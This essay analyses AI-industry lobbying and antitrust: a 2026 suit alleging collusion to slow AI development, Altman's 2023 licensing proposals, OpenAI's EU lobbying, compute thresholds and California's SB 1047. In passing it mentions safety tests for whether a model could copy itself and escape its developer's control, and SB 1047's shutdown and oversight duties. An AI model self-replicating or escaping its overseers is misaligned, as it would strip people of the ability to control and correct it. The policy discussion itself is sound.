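The difference between lobbying and making a private agreement is central to a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought the case in a federal court in northern California and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

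According to the complaint, most of the coordination happened in public on a single day. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees called on the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development.

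The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Huamani quotes them as objecting to a "shortcut" in which the companies replace individual accountability with "collective restraint". This matches the distinction in *Pennington*. If Congress limits the pace of development at the companies' request, elected officials have made the decision and voters can remove them, whereas customers have no say in a pace the companies settle on among themselves.

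The July statement looks like ordinary petitioning, which *Noerr-Pennington* would probably protect. The exchange on 12 September is harder to classify. Part of Amodei's essay also petitioned the government, asking it to mediate or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs could present this as agreement to act without permission, but it could equally mean safety work that OpenAI would do by itself.

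The plaintiffs must show an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a case cannot proceed on a complaint that shows only rivals behaving alike. Four executives can publicly favour the same idea without committing themselves to anything, and praising an essay does not set a date or a limit. But an agreement can be illegal without being secret or written. By early December 2026 there was no reported ruling on any of these questions.

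Good intentions would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability if an agreement existed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a possible obstacle to weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety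 work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

Motive thus matters little in antitrust law. Companies may lobby together for a law they want only because it would ruin a competitor, but they may not agree to restrain competition, even if they sincerely fear a disaster. This makes sense as a way of deciding who should set the rules, but it gives little help in judging whether the companies are sincere.

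Officials and critics have nevertheless treated the request for an exemption as evidence of bad faith. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. He thought they wanted barriers that would keep out challengers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

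But a sincere company may also want its rivals to slow down, and it would need legal permission to discuss this with them. The terms of its request would be more informative than the fact that it asked. An incumbent would gain little protection from permission to share test results about dangerous capabilities, but could gain much more from permission to agree on release dates. Amodei described his waiver as narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators.

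President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, but his reason conflicts with Ferguson's. Ferguson expected regulation to protect the leading companies, whereas Trump asked why industry leaders would want rules that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right about the cost, the companies' support for strong rules would be good evidence of principle under the burden test.

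## Calls for AI licensing since 2023, and lobbying over the EU AI Act

Ferguson and Trump were responding to calls for AI regulation in 2026, but leading companies had made similar calls three years earlier. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. The senators were not considering a licensing bill at the time. But in Brussels, where legislators were close to agreeing on the EU AI Act, OpenAI had been arguing for lighter rules since 2022.

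### The licensing proposals of 2023

When a senator asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge, Altman proposed three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Independent experts would audit whether each model met the standards.

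Altman said the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was to measure the computation used in training, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time. Under those terms, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, then its best model, without a licence.

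Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's proposal later that month. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft described what a licence might involve. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it before release. The developer would keep monitoring the model once customers were using it.

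Microsoft also proposed licences for the data centres that run such models. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards, and developers would have to use a licensed facility. Microsoft rents out data centres and had built one in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, for OpenAI's exclusive use. The rule would have sent business to whichever cloud companies qualified, surely including Microsoft. The company said developers could choose among several suppliers or get a licence for their own facilities. These options would have reduced its advantage but not removed it.

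That September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported a licensing framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, called it a strong and positive step but noted that many important details remained to be settled. Supporting this outline committed Microsoft more firmly than endorsing the idea of licensing would have, but the company could still have objected to almost any bill that followed.

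Other large companies disagreed. IBM's witness at the May hearing, Christina Montgomery, said Congress should regulate risky uses of AI through existing agencies. Google told the US Commerce Department in June that it preferred existing regulators, with technical advice from a central agency, to a "Department of AI" (Competition Policy International). The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* describes the same split between Google on one side and OpenAI and Microsoft on the other. Google had about as much reason as OpenAI to want start-ups kept out, so its opposition is evidence against the idea that licensing obviously benefited every incumbent.

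Employees of all three companies nevertheless contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and that governments might license the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. The paper noted that contributors were not speaking for their employers.

### Licensing as a barrier to entry

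In June 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against these proposals in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training got cheaper, it would have to monitor more and more of them, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would gain a few years at most.

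They also argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of applications might then share one model's security flaws, and those companies would decide what chatbots could say. The companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

These objections conflict, because licensing cannot protect incumbents for long if training becomes too cheap to police. Both can be right only if honest start-ups obey the law while malicious developers ignore it, in which case licensing would reduce competition and add little safety. This is less likely while training a leading model still requires a huge data centre, which a regulator can find.

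Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, also warned that heavy requirements could shut out smaller companies, but he still wanted a safety review before any widespread release. Altman agreed about the danger of rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one couldn't. But when Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration in the industry, Altman said it had benefits as well as risks, because regulators would have fewer companies to watch. This is a reasonable point about safety, but it also suits the interests of a company already at the frontier.

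Others doubted that licensing would work as safety policy. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examined approval regulation, in which a government licenses a product, such as a drug, partly on the basis of required experiments. They concluded that a simple copy of that system would suit frontier AI badly. A Brookings commentary argued that licensing alone was not enough, especially if it covered only models above a certain scale.

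### Whom a compute threshold catches

Before training starts, a developer can work out whether a model will cross a compute threshold. Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, nearly four times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

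DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released later that year, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model competed with leading American ones. The AI Act still lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30, including models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers to report training runs above a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOPs. No publicly known model had reached that threshold at the time. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was probably among the first to do so, and other frontier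 developers have probably passed it since. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators also used the 10²⁶ threshold.

Figures in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay allow a rough estimate of what reaching these thresholds would have cost a small company in 2023. Falcon, then one of the best open models, was trained on 384 chips for 60 days, which they estimate cost less than $1 million. Even at the chips' top speed, that is only about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. At the lowest rental price they cite, reaching 10²⁵ FLOPs would have cost at least $13 million, and reaching 10²⁶ at least $130 million. Because chips rarely run at full speed, the real computing costs would have been two or three times higher, and the company would also have had to pay for salaries and failed experiments.

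A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs therefore protected nearly every small firm in 2023, and it also did little to restrain companies that had no plans to train a model that large. As Ball warned, a fixed threshold eventually catches smaller firms too, and by then the incumbents have compliance departments and years of experience with the regulator. Raising the threshold as training runs grow would spare the smaller firms, but better algorithms would also let more dangerous models stay below it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 each year. If better algorithms alone reduced the compute needed for language models at that rate, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOPs would take 10²⁵ about four years later.

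The requirements above the threshold matter as much as its level. Having to report a training run costs a well-funded challenger very little. Having to get a licence can cost it much more, because the regulator may delay or refuse approval after the challenger has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Incumbents gain most when new models need a licence but existing ones can stay on the market without one, as Marlboro could under the 2009 tobacco law.

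Altman's preferred capability threshold would match the danger more closely than a compute threshold, and Microsoft also wanted to move to capabilities after starting with compute. But a developer may not know what a model can do until it has finished training it, and a start-up would find that uncertainty harder to bear than OpenAI would. Because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a very large amount of compute as an initial way to pick out models for scrutiny.

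Under the threshold test, Altman's request to exempt small firms is some evidence that he was not trying to crush start-ups. It is weak evidence about whether he hoped to slow a large new rival, since such a company would also have needed a licence.

### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. The most important was a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. The draft AI Act reserved its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI did not want general-purpose models such as GPT-3 to be put in that category by default.

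One of the paper's four main requests concerned an exemption for general-purpose models. One draft of the Act would have exempted a model if its provider ruled out high-risk uses in the instructions, unless the provider had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse, and suggested exempting providers that regularly checked for it and took reasonable steps against it. The criticism was sensible, although OpenAI's wording would also have secured the company an exemption.

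OpenAI's second request was to drop a proposal to classify systems as high-risk if they generated text that people could mistake for human writing. It preferred to rely on a separate duty to tell people when they were dealing with AI. It also asked to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time, provided that it reversed any update that turned out to be harmful. It wanted uses such as drafting job advertisements and exam questions kept out of the high-risk category, but accepted that systems used to decide whom to hire belonged there.

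The European Parliament's version of June 2023 met several of these requests. It left out the proposal on human-sounding text and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Providers of "foundation models", large models that other products run on, had a shorter list of duties instead, including assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

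OpenAI may not have caused these changes, since Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to risky uses instead of on those that build general-purpose models. Parliament's version was also not the final law. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the Act the EU adopted in 2024 has separate duties for general-purpose models, with more for the most capable ones. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label for its models but still became subject to duties that its 2022 paper had not requested, such as testing models for systemic risks.

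OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at policymakers' request, in response to the draft Act at the time, and that the Act had since changed a great deal. It also said it had supported making foundation models a separate category. The dates give this explanation some support, because ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). OpenAI may also have changed its mind about how much regulation its models needed. But in May 2023, the month he asked the Senate for licensing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

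### Applying the consistency test

A company could sincerely hold both of OpenAI's positions. Altman wanted licences for future models with dangerous capabilities, while OpenAI objected to EU drafts that might have imposed strict duties on GPT-3 because someone could use it in hiring. Microsoft can make a similar defence of its own lobbying in Brussels.

The difference in how much effort OpenAI made is harder to explain away. In Brussels, it proposed new wording for the clauses it disliked. At the Senate hearing, it called for much stricter rules but had no draft text, and when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should require a licence, Altman first offered to follow up later. Like ExxonMobil with the carbon tax, OpenAI was most specific about the law that was likely to pass. The contrast also has an innocent explanation, because EU officials had a draft for OpenAI to comment on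 and the senators did not.

A general call for licensing therefore reveals little about motive when no bill exists. In the model of an endorsement, *q* is close to zero, so the company earns goodwill whether or not it wants to be bound by the rule. The call can still influence which problems legislators work on. Licensing future systems would not affect current products, whereas Montgomery urged senators to hold companies accountable for harm their AI was already doing. Altman's testimony became more useful as evidence later, when observers could compare his public position with what he did next.

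### The EU's code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they are meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

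Signing the code was a modest commitment because the Act also binds companies that refuse to sign. For example, OpenAI tells customers that it publishes summaries of its training data because the Act requires it to. Signatories accept the code's methods and in return get a simpler way to prove that they comply with the Act.

xAI's partial signature is more informative than a full one. The company accepted the chapter about severe risks and rejected the one about copyright, so it was not simply opposed to regulation. Meta may have had a real legal objection, or it may have wanted lighter duties. A list of changes that would have won its signature would have helped to settle which.

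### Altman's reversal and the proposals of 2026

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reports. He opposed requiring government approval before a model's release, a requirement that had been central to his 2023 proposal.

In 2023 Altman wanted licences for systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had released several by 2025, which should have strengthened his original argument, so more capable models alone cannot explain his change of position. After two years of releases without a catastrophe, he may have decided that the danger was smaller than he had feared. He may also have worried more about China, especially after DeepSeek's success. He had already told senators in 2023 that a licensing agency might slow American companies and let China get ahead.

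Politics explains the timing at least as well. In 2023 the senators were mainly interested in safety, and one of them, Lindsey Graham, proposed licensing to Altman. By 2025 the government had turned against regulation, and Altman's testimony had moved in the same direction. The shift counts against OpenAI on the tightening test, but only mildly, because no licensing bill had come close to passing.

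By July 2026 Altman was again asking for oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan with those of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Amodei went further and asked for a federal agency that could block a model's release from the start.

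Hassabis wanted a standards body like FINRA, which the US brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily. According to SiliconANGLE, he wrote that once the tests had proved reliable, models could be required to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)).

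Accounts of the review period's length differ. Fortune (2026) describes developers submitting models at least 30 days before release, which would delay any finished model by at least a month. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) says up to 30 days, which would limit the delay to a month.

Hassabis's plan is broadly consistent with Google's 2023 position, since an industry-funded body is not a "Department of AI". But industry funding creates a risk of capture. Steel conduit makers, for example, used a private standards association against a competitor. Axios also points out that the leading developers already have the lawyers and security teams to pass certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle more.

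There were good reasons to change one's mind by 2026. AI models had become much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that summer worried officials twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. But those interventions also gave a purely self-interested company a reason to support certification, since a predictable 30-day review would be better for it than the risk of a sudden government order. Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan, but for the same reason their praise is weak evidence that they supported it on principle.

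The government was considering a specific plan this time, unlike in 2023. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal three days after Hassabis published his own. The mandatory stage would be the better test of the companies' motives. A company that mainly wanted to avoid sudden orders would have little reason to push for tests that could keep its own model off the market, unless it expected its rivals to fail them more often.

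## California's SB 1047: who supported it, who opposed it, and what they asked to change

When Altman called for licensing in 2023, the senators had no licensing bill to vote on. A year later, AI companies had a specific bill to support or oppose, California's Senate Bill 1047. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both chambers passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have made developers of the largest models plan for catastrophes, hire auditors and answer to the state's attorney general, though it did not require licences. Because it came so close to becoming law, the companies' letters from its last weeks are better evidence of their motives than anything they told Congress in 2023.

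### What the bill required

The final text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer kept its duties for the modified copy. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the compute needed to qualify.

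The duties all concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A final clause covered other harms of similar severity.

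Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and guard against them. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to copies other people ran from published weights. Before release, the developer had to test the model and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

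The bill also required developers to publish their protocols with sensitive parts removed, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It required data-centre operators to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it). To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

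### The amendments of August 2024

Many of these terms date from 15 August, when the Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3 with a long set of amendments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, summarized them publicly in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anthropic had sent the committee its own list three weeks earlier, so the two can be compared.

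| Before the amendments | After them | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties possible without any harm | Penalties only for harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, with some exceptions |
| A new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers | No division; its main duties go to the Government Operations Agency | Anthropic, and others worried about overhead |
| Developers must give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers must take "reasonable care" | Anthropic had criticised the old standard |
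| Compliance statements under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty | Anthropic |
| Developers and cloud companies must publish uniform prices | No pricing rule | Anthropic, start-ups and larger companies |
| Fine-tuning rule based on compute alone | Fine-tuners exempt below $10 million | Anthropic; Calvin cites protection of open source |
| Developers must specify tests before training | Developers must record tests before release | Anthropic |
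| Contractors need their own whistleblowing process | Contractors can use the developer's process | Anthropic wanted contractors left out entirely |

Anthropic did not get every change it asked for. It wanted 15 days to report a safety incident, but the limit stayed at 72 hours. It asked to delete the customer checks for data centres, which it said duplicated federal rules, and the catch-all clause in the definition of critical harm, but the final bill kept both. It also wanted the state to be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and the final bill allowed either.

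Some changes made the bill stricter. The agency's rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties. Developers had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports that they would previously have sent only to the government. Between June and August, the start date for audits moved from 2028 to 2026, but the audits became much weaker. The June draft required a developer to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model, while under the final bill the auditor only wrote a report, whose recommendations the developer could ignore.

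News coverage overstated the change to enforcement. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until after a catastrophe. But the final text still allowed penalties for an imminent threat, and injunctions before any harm. The June draft had allowed injunctions only for harm or imminent risk, while the final bill relied on California's general law on injunctions, which, according to Calvin, requires a threat of irreparable injury.

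### What the companies said

In its letter of 23 July, marked "support if amended", Anthropic (2024) told the committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested, and said it might do so if they made only some. It mainly asked them to replace most enforcement before harm with what it called deterrence. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what went into it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability for the damage.

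On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It now thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek injunctions and about how the state would shape the audits. Anthropic said companies like itself could manage the compliance burden, but it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

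OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI shared the goal of safe development. But he argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because they affect national security and competition with China, and that states could deal with narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. He also warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

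Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a slight exaggeration, because Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing safety plans about weapons. But Kwon suggested no amendments and did not say any of the bill's duties would be too expensive or impossible to meet. He named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education, and none would require OpenAI to make its models safer.

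Anthropic agreed that national security might be best handled by the federal government, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI's preference for federal law would be more credible if it had named a binding federal bill and lobbied for it. Without that, it resembles ExxonMobil's preference for a worldwide carbon tax. OpenAI may sincerely have thought that 50 sets of state rules would be worse than a delay, but then it could have asked California to include a clause ending its law once Congress passed an equivalent.

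Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said the company agreed with Wiener's goals but feared the bill's effect on innovation, "particularly on open source innovation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the bill could have made it responsible for copies that other people had altered and that it could not monitor.

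The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had raised a similar problem in June. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's training had reportedly used 13 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore alter a model significantly while staying far below the fine-tuning threshold, and the committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of the result. The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" eased this problem because developers no longer had to promise a result. Meta declined to discuss the amendments with the newspaper. McKinley had said a week earlier that the bill was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". That may have been true, but it gave legislators little guidance on what to change.

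Google also disapproved of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. This is at least consistent with its 2023 preference for existing regulators over a new AI agency.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building a large model of its own, endorsed the bill shortly before the Assembly voted, calling the decision a "tough call" (Ghaffary, 2024). His support probably meant accepting a burden on his own company, because xAI's next models were likely to cross the bill's threshold. It was also consistent with his signing a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He may instead have wanted to slow OpenAI, which was well ahead of xAI, since both the pause and the bill would have burdened it. But the bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI, which was newer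 and had less experience with safety plans, so this motive explains his support for the pause better than his support for the bill.

### Employees, investors and academics

Some of the bill's supporters worked for companies that opposed it. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. According to LAist, the Assembly's privacy committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections soon afterwards, and Wiener expanded that part of the bill. When OpenAI announced its opposition in August, two of its former researchers wrote a letter criticising the decision and the company's approach to safety (DailyAI, *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*, 2024). In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta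 and xAI, asked Newsom to sign the bill.

Current employees who publicly contradict their employer risk their careers, and many own shares that a costly law could make less valuable. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that they were sincere, and stronger evidence than a company's press release. They are also some evidence that people who understood the technology found the bill's duties workable. But the signers volunteered and were a small fraction of these companies' staff, so they may not represent their colleagues' views.

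Investors mostly opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that it would discourage investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) warned that it would harm California's economy, noting that more than 4,200 AI start-ups in the state had raised money since 2020. Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies, said in a letter that the bill could "undermine competition", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Start-ups also complained about vague language and liability for other people's misuse of their models.

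Very few start-ups could have spent $100 million on computing for a single model, so the bill would not have applied to most of those that opposed it. Start-ups and their investors could still have had good reasons to oppose it. A start-up that builds its product on Llama would suffer if Meta stopped publishing new versions, and an investor hopes that some of its companies will one day be large enough for the law to cover. These reasons mostly concern lost future opportunities, but some of the public criticism gave the impression that ordinary start-ups would soon have to do compliance paperwork.

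Academics disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, supported it. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, opposed it even after the August changes, which he called "more about optics than substance". He told the Los Angeles Times that the changes appeased a couple of leading AI companies without addressing the concerns of universities and open-source developers.

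### Did the bill protect the largest developers or bind them?

Critics of SB 1047 said it would protect the largest AI companies from competition, while supporters said those companies were fighting it because it would bind them.

The cost threshold is the best evidence against the first accusation. SB 1047 also required a training cost of $100 million, which met Ball's objection that a fixed compute threshold eventually catches smaller firms. At 2023 prices, 10²⁶ operations cost at least $130 million, so the compute and cost thresholds roughly coincided. If prices then halved, a training run of that size would cost about $65 million and the bill would no longer cover it.

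Relative to spending, the burden would still have been heaviest for a company just above the threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 5% of the compute bill for a $100 million model but only 0.5% for a $1 billion one. A new company with $100 million to spend on a single training run might have found this annoying, but it seems unlikely to have been a decisive barrier next to the cost of training.

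Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what complying with SB 1047 would have cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous" because they resembled what developers already said they did. In its July letter, Anthropic reported that it had applied its own safety policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to train a covered model. A letter publicised in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* warned of "burdensome compliance costs". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had a reason to exaggerate the costs, and the committee had a reason to play them down.

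OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which also counts against the theory that it protected large developers. If they had expected it to shut out competitors without much burden on themselves, they should have welcomed it. They may have misjudged their interests, but companies with large legal and policy departments are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

Support for the bill could still have been rent-seeking in a subtler way, because the bill might have made Meta stop publishing its best models. That would have helped companies that sell access to closed models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's opposition fits this theory, but OpenAI's does not, because the bill would have hampered one of its main competitors.

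The second accusation is more convincing, but it also has a problem. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports Wiener's claim that his bill wrote into law commitments the largest companies had already made. If he was right, the companies had little to lose. One answer is that SB 1047 would have stopped companies from abandoning their voluntary commitments when they became inconvenient. It would also have let a jury compare a company's safety plan with a competitor's after a disaster. A company could dislike both prospects even if it intended to keep every promise, because it couldn't be sure how a court would interpret "reasonable care".

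Opposition to the bill therefore shows that these companies expected it to hurt them more than it helped them, but not whether they objected to the safety work or to the legal risk. Their internal cost estimates would help to answer this, as would their response to an offer of the same duties with clearer legal standards. A company worried only about vague wording should accept that offer.

### Anthropic's amendments as repair or as removal

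Anthropic's amendments seem to fix flaws in the bill if one accepts the company's account of the science. In its July letter, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency might force companies to adopt the wrong ones. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they used it. A developer that must satisfy a regulator may keep using a bad test because it is the approved one, rather than learn from such problems and revise its plan.

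The amendments may also have saved the bill, at least in the Assembly. Ghaffary reported an initial tally of 41 votes to 9, and 41 is the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-member chamber. Members can add their votes later, and the official result was 48 to 16, according to LegiPlex. In the Senate, opposition grew despite the concessions, from a 32 to 1 vote for the stronger version in May to a 30 to 9 vote for the weaker one in August.

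The less charitable reading is that Anthropic removed the enforcement that mattered most. The bill was meant to prevent disasters, and a penalty imposed after mass casualties has failed to do that. In its letter, Anthropic even presented it as an advantage that "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk" could choose not to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", though most of the peril would have fallen on other people.

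Liability after the fact also deters too little when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend $300 million to remove the risk, although the public would be much better off if it did. In its August letter, Anthropic mentioned insurance rules and private regulators as other ways to give companies an incentive. These could reduce the problem, but SB 1047 included neither.

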